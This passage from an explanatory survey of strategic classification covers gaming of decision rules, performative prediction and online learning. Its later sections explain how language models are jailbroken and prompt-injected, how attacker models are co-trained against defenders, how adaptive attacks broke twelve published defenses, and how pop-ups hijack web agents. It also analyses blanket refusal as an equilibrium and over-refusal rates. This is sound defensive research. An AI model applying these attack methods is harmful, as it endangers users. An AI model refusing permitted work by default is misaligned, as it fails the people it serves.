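Once everyone presents their true score, the decision-maker would do better to drop the lottery and accept exactly those above 0.5, and applicants who expect this will start inflating their scores again. Braverman and Garg prove that any lottery more accurate than the best deterministic rule has this flaw, so such a lottery works only if the decision-maker can commit to it. They point out that the law may also require the decision-maker to treat equal applicants the same, and that a single university among many has little reason to keep up a lottery for the good of the whole system.

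Noise in the scores can have the same effect without a promise from the decision-maker. In the two-score example, suppose the test reports the wrong score a quarter of the time, and the decision-maker accepts everyone with a reported 2. An applicant with a true 2 passes 75 percent of the time and one with a true 1 passes 25 percent of the time, so turning a 1 into a 2 gains 0.5, which equals the cost of the change. Nobody changes their score, and the rule is right 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when the scores are exact. The decision-maker also has no reason to change the rule, since three out of four people with a reported 2 are qualified.

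Braverman and Garg give other examples in which noise raises accuracy, and some in which it also makes the rule equally accurate for two groups with different costs. They suggest that limiting what a decision-maker may see is easier to enforce than making it ignore what it has seen. But the right amount of noise depends on the applicants' costs, and too much makes the scores useless.

### Keeping applicants in the dark

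Organisations often keep their criteria secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues object that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because criteria leak and outsiders can learn them from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies applicants who try to learn a secret rule. It defines the price of opacity as the prediction error of a strategy-robust classifier when it is secret minus its error when it is public. It also gives a condition under which this price is positive, so that publishing is the better policy.

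Secrecy can make the bar at 0.75 less accurate. Suppose the decision-maker raises the bar from 0.5 to 0.75 without telling anyone. Qualified people between 0.5 and 0.75 believe they will pass as they are, so they do nothing and fail. A quarter of the decisions are wrong. The same rule makes no errors when everyone knows it, because qualified applicants below 0.75 then know how far they have to climb.

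A decision-maker who knew what applicants believed about the cutoff could exploit any mistake in those beliefs. If everyone thinks the cutoff is 0.5, unqualified applicants who raise their scores to pass will stop at exactly 0.5. A secret cutoff slightly higher would then reject them all without affecting anyone else, until applicants found out.

### Retraining on people who react

Many organisations retrain their model on recent data whenever its accuracy drops, instead of calculating their applicants' best responses. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, asked where this process leads. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes what it was meant to predict. Strategic classification is one case. In another, a bank charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, which makes default more likely.

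Let P_θ be the distribution of data that appears after an organisation deploys a model with parameters θ. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data it brings about:

$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_\theta}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that this model brings about:

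$$\theta_{PS}\in\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_{\theta_{PS}}}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Retraining a stable model produces the same model. Perdomo and colleagues point out that in strategic classification, the optimal model is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the decision-maker as leader. A stable model is part of a Nash equilibrium, because the model and the applicants' behavior are best responses to each other.

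The two can differ, as in the running example. Suppose the bar starts at 0.5, and after each round the decision-maker learns who was qualified and moves the bar only if that would have improved that round's decisions. Applicants between 0.25 and 0.5 all present a score of 0.5, so almost everyone with that score is unqualified, and a bar just above 0.5 would have been better. In the next round, applicants climb to the new bar, and a slightly higher one would again have been better.

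As retraining raises the bar, a larger share of the people who move up to it are qualified. At 0.625 the share reaches half, and raising the bar further would no longer reduce errors on the data. Retraining stops there, and an eighth of all applicants are admitted despite being unqualified, although a bar at 0.75 would make no errors. If the bar rose to 0.75, the qualified half of the people gathered at 0.625 would move up to it and the unqualified half could not. Retraining does not account for this because it uses only the scores people have already presented, and on those scores a higher bar would reject everyone at 0.625.

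The gap also appears when a prediction changes the outcome itself. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a feature X is +1 or −1, the model predicts that an event will happen with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + sθX, where s measures how strongly the prediction influences the event. For squared loss,

$$\theta_{PS}=\frac{\mu}{1-s},\qquad \theta_{PO}=\frac{\mu}{1-2s}$$

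When μ and s are both 0.2, the stable model has θ = 0.25. For X = +1 it predicts 75 percent, which is the true probability, and its loss is 0.1875. The optimal model has θ = 1/3. For X = +1 it predicts 83 percent when the true probability is 77 percent, but its loss is lower, at 0.1833, because its exaggerated forecast makes the event easier to predict.

Retraining converges here. It replaces θ by μ + sθ, so the distance to the stable point shrinks to a fifth in each round: 0.2, 0.24, 0.248, 0.2496. Perdomo and colleagues' general theorem has three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, curving upwards at a rate of at least γ. Its gradient must change at a rate of at most β when the model or the data change. And the data must not overreact: when the model moves by some distance, the distribution may move by at most s times that distance. (The measure for distributions is the earth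 mover's distance, the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other.) One round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most sβ/γ, so if

$$s<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

retraining converges to the only stable point there is.

If any one of the conditions fails, Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which retraining never settles. There may not even be a stable point. Suppose a model predicts a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

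Perdomo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far apart the stable and optimal models can be. If the loss changes at a rate of at most L when the data change, the models are at most 2Ls/γ apart. This guarantees that they are close only when L is small. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example with squared loss in which the stable model can be worse than the optimal one by any amount. In another of its examples, s lies between γ/2β and γ/β, and methods that seek a stable point converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

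Organisations may still settle for a stable model, because the optimal one is hard to find and hard to recognise. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues explain in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that an organisation can check whether a model is stable by deploying it and seeing whether retraining changes it. To confirm that the model is optimal, the organisation would have to know how people would react to every other model. *Performative Prediction* assumes that people react smoothly, instead of modelling applicants' costs and aims. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) treats this as the main difference between the performative prediction framework and strategic classification.

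### The slower side leads

These models all assume that applicants respond at once to whatever the decision-maker deploys. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) drop this assumption and argue that the relative speed of the two sides decides who leads. A provider that leaves its spam filter in place for months is the leader, as in the earlier models. If the provider retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the filter has already adjusted to the spammers' messages for most of the week. The spammers then do best to choose messages by anticipating how the provider will react, which makes them the leaders.

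Zrnic and colleagues prove this for two sides that learn by trial and error. They divide time into epochs, and in each epoch the slower side updates once, then the faster side updates many times. The faster side gets close to its best response within each epoch, so the slower side is in effect the leader in a Stackelberg game. A platform that can choose how often it updates can therefore choose whether to lead or follow.

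Both sides can prefer the same order of moves here, whereas in a zero-sum game each would want to move second. In Zrnic and colleagues' simplest example, the decision-maker uses linear regression to predict an outcome y from a feature x whose true weight is 1. Applicants can raise x by up to B without changing y. If they raise it by m, the decision-maker's best weight is 1/(1 + m²), and the applicants' predicted outcome rises by m/(1 + m²). The table gives the result for B = 3.

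| Who leads | Applicants raise x by | Weight on x | Applicants' gain | Decision-maker's added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Applicants | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Applicants who move first inflate a feature less, because they know that the decision-maker will discount it if they inflate it. The feature then remains more useful, which benefits both sides. If B is 1 or less, the order of moves makes no difference.

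To reach the second row, applicants have to act together, even if the decision-maker is fast. If each applicant responds only to the current weight, they all raise x by the full 3, and constant retraining ends in the first row. Acting together is hard because one applicant's restraint has almost no effect on the weight, and anyone who inflates x while the others hold back does better than by holding back too. The model avoids this problem by treating the applicants as one player. Zrnic and colleagues cite a report of real coordination, in which ride-sharing drivers logged off together, waited for the falling supply to trigger higher prices, and then came back.

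The regression also has no constant term, a restriction that is easy to lift. If the decision-maker could subtract the expected inflation from every prediction, inflation would do no harm whichever side moved first. The result for logistic regression is stronger evidence, because only unqualified applicants manipulate there, so subtracting a constant can't correct for it. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when the applicants lead. In their simulations, both sides did strictly better when applicants could change their features by up to 2 and at most half of them were qualified. With a limit of 1, or with 90 percent qualified, the two equilibria were the same.

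### Learning from one applicant at a time

A new lender may have no past data and must learn from applicants as they arrive. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) uses a graph to represent what applicants can do. Each point is a profile, and a line between two profiles means that a person with one can present the other. In each round, the learner publishes a rule, and an applicant chosen by an adversary presents a reachable profile that passes, if there is one. The learner sees only the presented profile and, later, whether the applicant was qualified.

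Without manipulation, a learner who knows that one of n rules is perfect can halve the list of candidates with every mistake and so make only about log₂ n mistakes. Ahmadi and colleagues show that this method can fail in every round when applicants manipulate. They also prove that if a profile can have up to D neighbours, any deterministic learner can be forced to make at least D − 1 mistakes.

A star-shaped graph shows why. One central profile has lines to D outer profiles, which have no other lines. The right rule accepts only one outer profile, so the qualified applicants are the people who have that profile and the people at the centre, who can present it. The learner has to find out which profile that is. If its rule accepts nobody, the adversary sends a qualified person from the centre, whom the rule rejects. If the rule accepts the central profile, the adversary sends an unqualified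 person from an outer profile, who gets in by presenting the central one. If the rule accepts only outer profiles, the adversary sends an unqualified person who has one of the accepted profiles. Each mistake rules out at most one outer profile, so the adversary can cause D − 1 mistakes.

Now let the learner choose one of the k remaining profiles at random, accept only that one, and announce the choice after the adversary has picked the applicant but before the applicant responds. People from the centre present the announced profile and get in, which is correct. An unqualified person from an outer profile gets in only if the learner happened to choose that profile, with probability 1/k, and the learner can cross the profile off in either case. A qualified person from the winning profile will probably be turned away, but this mistake reveals the winner. The expected number of mistakes is at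 most

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1D$$

which is about log D. With 1,000 outer profiles, a deterministic learner makes at least 999 mistakes in the worst case and this one makes at most 7.5 on average.

The learner benefits from announcing its random draw before applicants respond. If it kept the draw hidden, a qualified person at the centre would have to guess which of the k profiles to present and would usually guess wrong, and the learner would gain almost no information. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that a learner who hides the draw until after applicants respond can suffer regret that grows in proportion to the number of applicants, while one who reveals it can keep regret growing more slowly. Regret here is measured against the best fixed rule, judged by how applicants would have responded to that rule. The defender of an image classifier gains by hiding the draw from the person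 who alters the picture, but here the learner needs to hide it only from the adversary who chooses the applicants, because qualified applicants share its interest in their being accepted.

Keeping the whole rule secret also hurts the learner in this setting. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), applicants can't see the current rule and respond to an average of past rules that weights each rule γ times as much as the next. The bound on the learner's mistakes is larger than with a published rule by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9, or by a factor that depends on the graph.

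The star might suggest that randomness always removes the dependence on D. For deterministic learners, Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Strategic Littlestone Dimension*, had found the exact number of mistakes that an adversary can force for any graph and any set of candidate rules, but no one had a lower bound for randomized learners. In February 2026, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, supplied one. Let d be the Littlestone dimension of the candidate rules, which is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when nobody manipulates. On the hardest problems, every learner, randomized or not, makes at least on the order of

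$$\min\big\{\sqrt{T\,d},\ d\,D\big\}$$

mistakes over T applicants. Once T exceeds dD², this is the same dD that deterministic learners already faced. With d = 5 and D = 100, randomizing can bring a large improvement during the first 50,000 applicants at most. The star is an easier problem than these, which is why log D is possible there.

For shorter runs, Hutton and colleagues give a randomized learner whose expected number of mistakes is on the order of √(T d log D). A simpler version, for n candidate rules, accepts everyone with probability √(log n / T) in each round and otherwise publishes a random rule from those not yet ruled out. Nobody manipulates when everyone gets in, so in those rounds the learner sees people's true profiles and can tell which candidate rules would have been wrong. With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 applicants, the learner accepts everyone in about 2.6 percent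 of rounds.

Often no candidate rule is perfect. Hutton and colleagues' learner then has regret on the order of √(T log n), the same as in ordinary online learning. The best earlier result for this problem grew like T^(3/4). They prove that a learner can reach the faster rate in general only by sometimes publishing rules that are not among the candidates. A lender who must choose from a fixed set of approved rules would therefore learn more slowly.

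## Language models: trained against an attacker, then tested by one that adapts

A chat assistant runs on a language model, a program that reads text and writes a reply. Developers train the model to help with most requests and refuse harmful ones, so it has to sort requests much as a filter sorts mail. In a jailbreak, a user disguises a harmful request so that the model will answer it. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, an email or a file that the model will read while it works for someone else, hoping to make it send the attacker private data or delete something.

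Like a spam filter, the model acts last in each exchange but commits to its policy first. Training fixes the model's weights, which determine the probability of every reply to every prompt, before the attacker writes anything. The attacker can then try one wording after another and keep whatever works.

### An attacker that learns alongside the defender

Adversarial training for pictures relies on gradients to find the worst attack. Text consists of separate words, which makes gradients much less useful, so researchers have put a second language model in the attacker's place. A typical round of training has four steps:

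1. The attacker receives a plain request, harmful or harmless, and rewrites it.
2. The defender replies to the rewritten request.
3. A judge, usually a third language model, scores the reply.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models so that outputs with high scores become more likely.

*Chasing Moving Targets* (2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, which uses one model as both attacker and defender. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, object that the two goals pull the shared weights in opposite directions. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, add that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is bound to be unsafe as a defender. Both groups train separate attacker and defender models.

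### A guarantee for every prompt

Wen and colleagues describe a game in which the attacker sends a prompt, then the defender reads it and replies. A reply counts as safe if the defender's reward, r_D, is at least 0. Their solution concept is the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker would never send in equilibrium. The attacker chooses the prompts that earn it the highest reward against such a defender.

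They prove that if every prompt has a refusal or other fallback reply with a reward of at least 0, then every reply the defender gives in such an equilibrium is safe. A defender that chooses at random among several replies to a prompt must be indifferent between them, so each earns the highest reward available for that prompt, which is at least 0 because of the fallback.

An ordinary Nash equilibrium guarantees less. Suppose the game is zero-sum, the best reply to prompt 1 earns the defender 0.5, and prompt 2 has a good reply worth 1 and a harmful one worth −1. The defender gives the harmful reply to prompt 2 a fifth of the time, so it earns 0.6 on average there. The attacker therefore always sends prompt 1, and the defender, never facing prompt 2, has no reason to improve its replies to it. This is a Nash equilibrium, but a real attacker who wants one harmful reply would send prompt 2 several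 times.

The theorem's proof doesn't involve the attacker. A defender that gave the best reply to every prompt would be safe however it was trained. Training needs the attacker because nobody can go through all prompts, and the attacker finds the ones that the defender still handles badly. Wen and colleagues call the exact equilibrium intractable for large language models, so they approximate it by training the defender for a number of steps with the attacker fixed, then the attacker with the defender fixed. Balcan and colleagues had shown that alternating like this can cycle for ever, but here training gradually stabilised.

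The defender's reward has two parts. The defender gains or loses for a safe or unsafe reply, and for refusing correctly or incorrectly. The table shows the totals if each part is worth 1.

| Original request | Reply | Safety | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Unsafe answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
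| Harmless | Safe answer | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker receives the negative of this total, plus a bonus for writing in the required format. A refusal never scores below 0, so the theorem's condition holds.

The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The first two rows use fixed sets of disguised harmful requests. In the next three, the automated attack programs PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo attacked each defender using requests from the HarmBench collection. The last row shows how many harmless requests the model answered when they were worded to look suspicious.

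| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| Attack success, PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| Attack success, TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| Attack success, AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |
| Harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 98.0% | 96.8% |

The defense looks much stronger on the fixed sets than against the attack programs. Part of the difference may come from the judges. Qwen3Guard, the model that supplied the training rewards, also judged the fixed sets, so the defender had learned to satisfy that judge. GPT-4o judged the attack programs.

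Wen and colleagues also removed parts of the game to see what each contributes. With no attacker, training on plain harmful requests cut attack success on WildJailbreak to 12.7 percent, lower than with the full method. But the model answered only 49.6 percent of the suspicious-looking harmless requests. Training against an attacker that had learned beforehand and then stayed fixed also gave 12.7 percent attack success, and the model answered 91.6 percent of those harmless requests. In this comparison, training against an attacker that kept learning made the defender more helpful but somewhat less safe.

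### A game that is not zero-sum

In MAGIC, the attacker's and defender's rewards are opposed except for the format bonus. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. The defender then trains against confusing prompts and learns little about deception.

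In their method, AdvGame, the defender should answer harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by giving safe information on a related subject. The attacker earns a reward only when the defender answers a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Gibberish helps neither player, and the attacker can't win unless its rewrite keeps the meaning of the original request.

The judge in AdvGame compares two replies and picks the better one, because language models are more reliable at comparing than at giving scores. Each player also pays a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the model it started as. If R(x, y) is the reward implied by the judge's choices for reply y to prompt x, the defender's best policy has the form

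$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the original model. The penalty makes the best policy unique for each player, from which Paulus and colleagues conclude that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

Unlike the equilibrium in MAGIC, this one leaves some probability on unsafe replies. Suppose the original model gives a safe and an unsafe reply equally often, and the safe one has a reward 0.5 higher. With β = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the equilibrium defender gives the safe reply e⁵, or about 148, times as often as the unsafe one, which it still gives 0.7 percent of the time. An attacker who sends the same prompt 100 times has about an even chance of getting the unsafe reply at least once.

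The argument for a single equilibrium also lets the defender's reply depend on the original request and on whether it was harmful, but a deployed model receives only the rewritten text. If the same text could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the best reply depends on how often each kind arrives, and therefore on the attacker's strategy. The rule that a rewrite must keep its meaning makes such cases rarer but can't rule them out.

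Paulus and colleagues update both models in every round instead of taking turns. They also generate the training conversations with a running average of recent versions of each model, so neither player reacts only to the opponent's latest move. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B are below. GCG is an attack program that needs the model's weights and writes unreadable strings of characters.

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
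|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 38.6% | 22.0% | 1.2% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| Attack success, PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Attack success, TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| Attack success, GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% |

AdvGame did no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG, which is consistent with AdvGame's attacker writing only natural language. On another small model, Llama3.1-8B, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 58.6 to 6.4 percent, but the share of harmless, suspicious-looking requests that the model answered also fell, from 98.8 to 69.9 percent. On XSTest, a separate set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the model became slightly more willing to answer.

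Here the learning attacker did improve safety. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 16.6 percent after training with a fixed attacker and 8.5 percent after training with a learning one. Other choices mattered more. A judge that scored replies one at a time raised the rate from 8.5 to 30.8 percent, and dropping the running average raised it to 49.5 percent. A version trained with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method used in MAGIC, was unstable and ended at 22.3 percent. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) note that others had reported the same trouble with GRPO in this setting, and they offer a version of co-training built on GRPO.

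### Co-training at OpenAI

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes co-training on the scale of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, practises against many defenders that are learning at the same time, so it learns to look for each one's weakness. It may test drafts on the defender before it submits an attack. It can alter only one tool result or a few unprotected files, and an attack that breaks these limits earns no reward. A defender earns reward for resisting the attack and for finishing the user's task.

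OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the attacker, also called GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of a set of prompt-injection scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13 percent. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message.

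All of these figures are OpenAI's own. GPT-Red had finished training before it supplied attacks for GPT-5.6, so the defender moved last in that test, as the corrected spam filter did in Dalvi and colleagues' experiments. The 0.05 percent doesn't measure how GPT-5.6 would fare against an attacker trained on GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues plan to keep training stronger attackers, and call robustness "far from solved".

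### Refusing everything

A model that refuses every request can't be tricked into a harmful answer. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) proves that always refusing is therefore an equilibrium strategy in a game that scores only safety, and that no other strategy has a better worst case. In this game the defender gets −1 if the conversation ends in harm and 0 otherwise, and the attacker gets the opposite. If refusing at every turn never causes harm, a defender that always refuses gets 0, the highest possible score, against every attacker. Neither side can then gain by changing strategy. The paper credits the result to an earlier 2026 paper, *The attacker in the mirror*, and extends it to whole conversations.

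The theorem in MAGIC starts from nearly the same assumption, that a safe refusal is always available. A model that refuses everything satisfies the theorem's conclusion, so a proof of safety in equilibrium does not show that the model is useful. Similarly, a filter that blocked all mail would have been unbeatable in the two-filter game of the first section, because the defender's losses did not count blocked honest messages.

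How much this matters depends on the reward. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), a judge scores each reply from 1 to 5, and the attacker's reward is (score − 1)/4. A refusal scores 1, so on this reward alone a defender can't do better than always refusing. MAGIC, AdvGame and GPT-Red all reward the defender for helping as well, but this makes blanket refusal a worse strategy only if the defender is good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With the totals in the table for MAGIC, and half of the requests harmful, refusing everything earns 1 on average. A defender that answers a share e of the harmful requests and refuses the same share of the harmless ones earns 2 − 3e, so it would do better to refuse everything if e is more than a third.

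La Malfa and colleagues propose to treat safety as a condition and helpfulness as the goal. If τ is the conversation, ω the user's purpose, and B a measure of helpfulness between 0 and 1, the defender σ_D should solve

$$\max_{\sigma_D}\ \min_{\omega\ \text{benign}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[B(\tau,\omega)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr[\text{harm}]=0\ \text{ for every attacker and every malicious }\omega$$

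A defender that refuses everything still meets the condition but gets the lowest possible helpfulness score, so any defender that is both safe and useful beats it.

Such a defender may not exist. The paper studies attackers who spread a harmful goal over several requests that each look harmless. If the same question completes the plan in one conversation and is innocent in another, a model that sees only the latest message must answer it with the same probability in both. It can then rule out harm only by never answering the honest user. Looking back over a fixed number of messages doesn't solve this in general, because the message that distinguishes the two conversations may be further back.

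A defender that keeps a running record of what matters for safety can escape the dilemma. For some problems with m relevant pieces, the record must distinguish 2^m situations, which takes only m bits of memory. Deciding whether a new message completes a harmful set can be much harder, because the number of checks may double with each remembered item. If the defender misses danger with probability at most δ in each turn, the probability of harm over N turns is at most Nδ, which is 15 percent for δ = 1 percent and N = 15.

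The positive result also assumes that no honest user ever needs an answer that would be dangerous to give a malicious user after the same conversation. That assumption often fails in medicine and computer security. The model must then refuse everyone who asks to meet the condition of zero harm, however rare malicious users are. A spam filter of the kind Dalvi and colleagues studied would instead weigh blocking legitimate mail against letting spam through, and tolerate some spam.

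The defenders La Malfa and colleagues trained fell well short of eliminating harm. On one test set, attack success against Qwen3.6-35B fell from 15.4 to 7.3 percent, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.4 to 6.7 percent. For Gemma4-26B, attack success fell 5.9 points, from 42.1 to 36.2 percent, while refusals of harmless prompts rose 10.5 points.

### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

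Researchers usually tested defenses on fixed collections of past jailbreaks and prompt injections, or ran a standard attack program without adjusting it to the defense. Athalye and colleagues had shown in 2018 how misleading such tests were for image classifiers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did the same for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The paper came out in October 2025 and appeared at USENIX Security in 2026.

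Nasr and colleagues took twelve published defenses and chose for each the attack they thought most likely to work. The attackers were programs that follow gradients, models trained by reinforcement learning, programs that search by trial and selection, and people. Depending on the attack, the attacker saw the model's weights, only its output probabilities, or only its answers. Every attacker had plenty of computing power.

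| How the defense works | Defense | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or marks to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Adds instructions to the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Trains the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
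| Filters text with a separate classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Filters text with a separate classifier | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks for tampering with a hidden task | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Checks for tampering with a hidden task | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defense |

Against the fixed attacks of a standard benchmark, attack success rates had been as low as 1 percent for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported 2 percent on the same benchmark. These rates were accurate for the attacks tested, but the defender in those tests moved after the attacker.

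MELON runs the model a second time with a secret, harmless task in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. An attacker who knew nothing about the defense succeeded in 76 percent of cases, so keeping the task secret lowered the attack's success rate by at most 19 points. As with the scrambled pictures of AprilPyone and Kiya, most of the attack's success did not require knowing the secret.

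Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest in which more than 500 people took part as attackers. The participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together succeeded every time, while the search program succeeded in 69 percent of cases. The comparison favours the humans, because a success by any one of several hundred people counted as a success for the group.

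The percentages aren't comparable across defenses, because the study tested each one on the benchmark its designers had used. The study also doesn't report how much time or computation an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense is not secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day, and by the standards of cryptography they are right. A provider may still care whether an attack takes a minute or a day, because many attackers will give up on a slow one. The paper also recommends filters as a partial protection against unskilled attackers. Developers can search for attacks on a large scale themselves. OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU hours, or 1,000 processors for 29 days, to look for jailbreaks that work across many requests to GPT-5.6.

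All three defenses that trained on known attacks failed almost completely. Nasr and colleagues compare them to image classifiers trained on weak attacks, and note that for image classifiers, only searching for new attacks during training has given real robustness. MAGIC and AdvGame do this, but neither was among the twelve defenses Nasr and colleagues tested. The designers of MAGIC and AdvGame used programs such as PAIR, TAP and GCG to test them, and AdvGame's designers ran these at default settings. These are the general-purpose tests that *The Attacker Moves Second* criticises, so the low attack success rates for co-trained models may not hold against an attack built for those models.

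### Attackers who get several rounds

Benchmarks from 2026 test defenders against attackers that move second. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another, reads the reply and tries again, for up to 15 rounds. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds. The attacks succeeded in 0 to 1 percent of cases on the first attempt and in 8.3 to 19.0 percent within 15 rounds.

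Some of that increase would occur without any adaptation. If each try had an independent 1 percent chance of success, Lucas and colleagues' formula for repeated attempts would give a 14 percent chance of at least one success after 15 tries. The upper end of the range is higher, which suggests that the attackers also learned from the replies, but we can't tell how much from the two figures.

Defenders with similar overall scores also differed widely in one scenario. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 8.3 percent of all cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 11.1 percent, a difference too small to show which was more robust, but in that scenario Claude failed 60 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7 percent. Three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them alone, so a test with a single attacker can miss many weaknesses.

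Repeated attempts also help an attacker against a model trained with MAGIC. In a test with conversations of several turns, training lowered the share of individual attacks that worked on Qwen2.5-7B from 50.7 to 43.0 percent. An attacker who could try ten approaches to each harmful request still succeeded on 85.4 percent of requests, compared with 94.9 percent before training. After training, all ten attempts failed on the other 14.6 percent of requests. That share would have been below 1 percent if the attempts had been independent.

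Defenses for web agents, which are models that click and type on websites for a user, did worse. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, gave the attacker control of a pop-up on a page the agent visits. The attacker knew how the defense worked but not its weights, and had up to ten rounds of feedback for each page. An attack counted only if the agent completed the harmful action, such as typing into a false sign-in form, before the defense raised an alarm. On average, attacks succeeded 91.87 percent of the time against ten defenses for agents that see only the screen, and 91.99 percent of the time against eleven for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. Pages refined against one agent also worked on others without further changes, so an attacker can refine a page on their own system and then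 use it against the real one without testing it there first.

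## Patching after release: the game played many times

The attackers in the web-agent tests could refine a pop-up over ten rounds while the defense stayed the same. But a provider that runs a spam filter or a chat assistant can change its defense whenever it notices a new attack. The attackers then look for another attack, the provider patches it, and this continues for as long as the service runs. Neither side stays the last mover for long, so the damage depends on how long each new attack works before the provider patches it.

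### Harm before the patch

Suppose attackers use a new attack u times a day, each use succeeds with probability p, and the provider takes d days to notice the attack and patch it. The expected number of successes before the patch is

$$H=u\,d\,p$$

If an attack is used 200 times a day and succeeds 40 percent of the time, and the provider takes five days to notice it and two more to patch it, the number of successes, H, is 200 × 7 × 0.4 = 560. A provider that noticed and patched the attack within a day would limit the successes to 80.

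Patching quickly matters even more when an attack spreads. If someone publishes the attack and attackers use it 10 times on the first day, then double their use each day, they make 70 attempts in the first three days and 1,270 in the first week.

A provider notices an attack sooner when attackers use it more often. Suppose the provider checks a random 1 percent of its model's replies and recognises every harmful one it checks. It will catch the attack after 100 successes on average, whether those take a day or a year. If patching takes two more days, attackers who succeed 80 times a day get about 260 harmful replies, and an attacker who succeeds once a day gets about 102. Patching therefore limits the harm from an attack that has to work many times, but it comes too late if a single success does serious damage.

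### Shifting weight between filters

A provider also has to decide how strongly to react to each attack. In the two-filter game, it could always install the filter that would have stopped the last message. A spammer who notices this sends the other type each time and gets every message through. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, studied a method that reacts more gradually, now known as multiplicative weights or Hedge. With N filters, it works as follows:

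1. Every filter starts with a weight of 1.
2. In each round, the provider draws a filter at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the round, the provider works out the loss ℓ, between 0 and 1, that each filter would have had.
4. It multiplies each filter's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where η is a fixed learning rate, and starts the next round.

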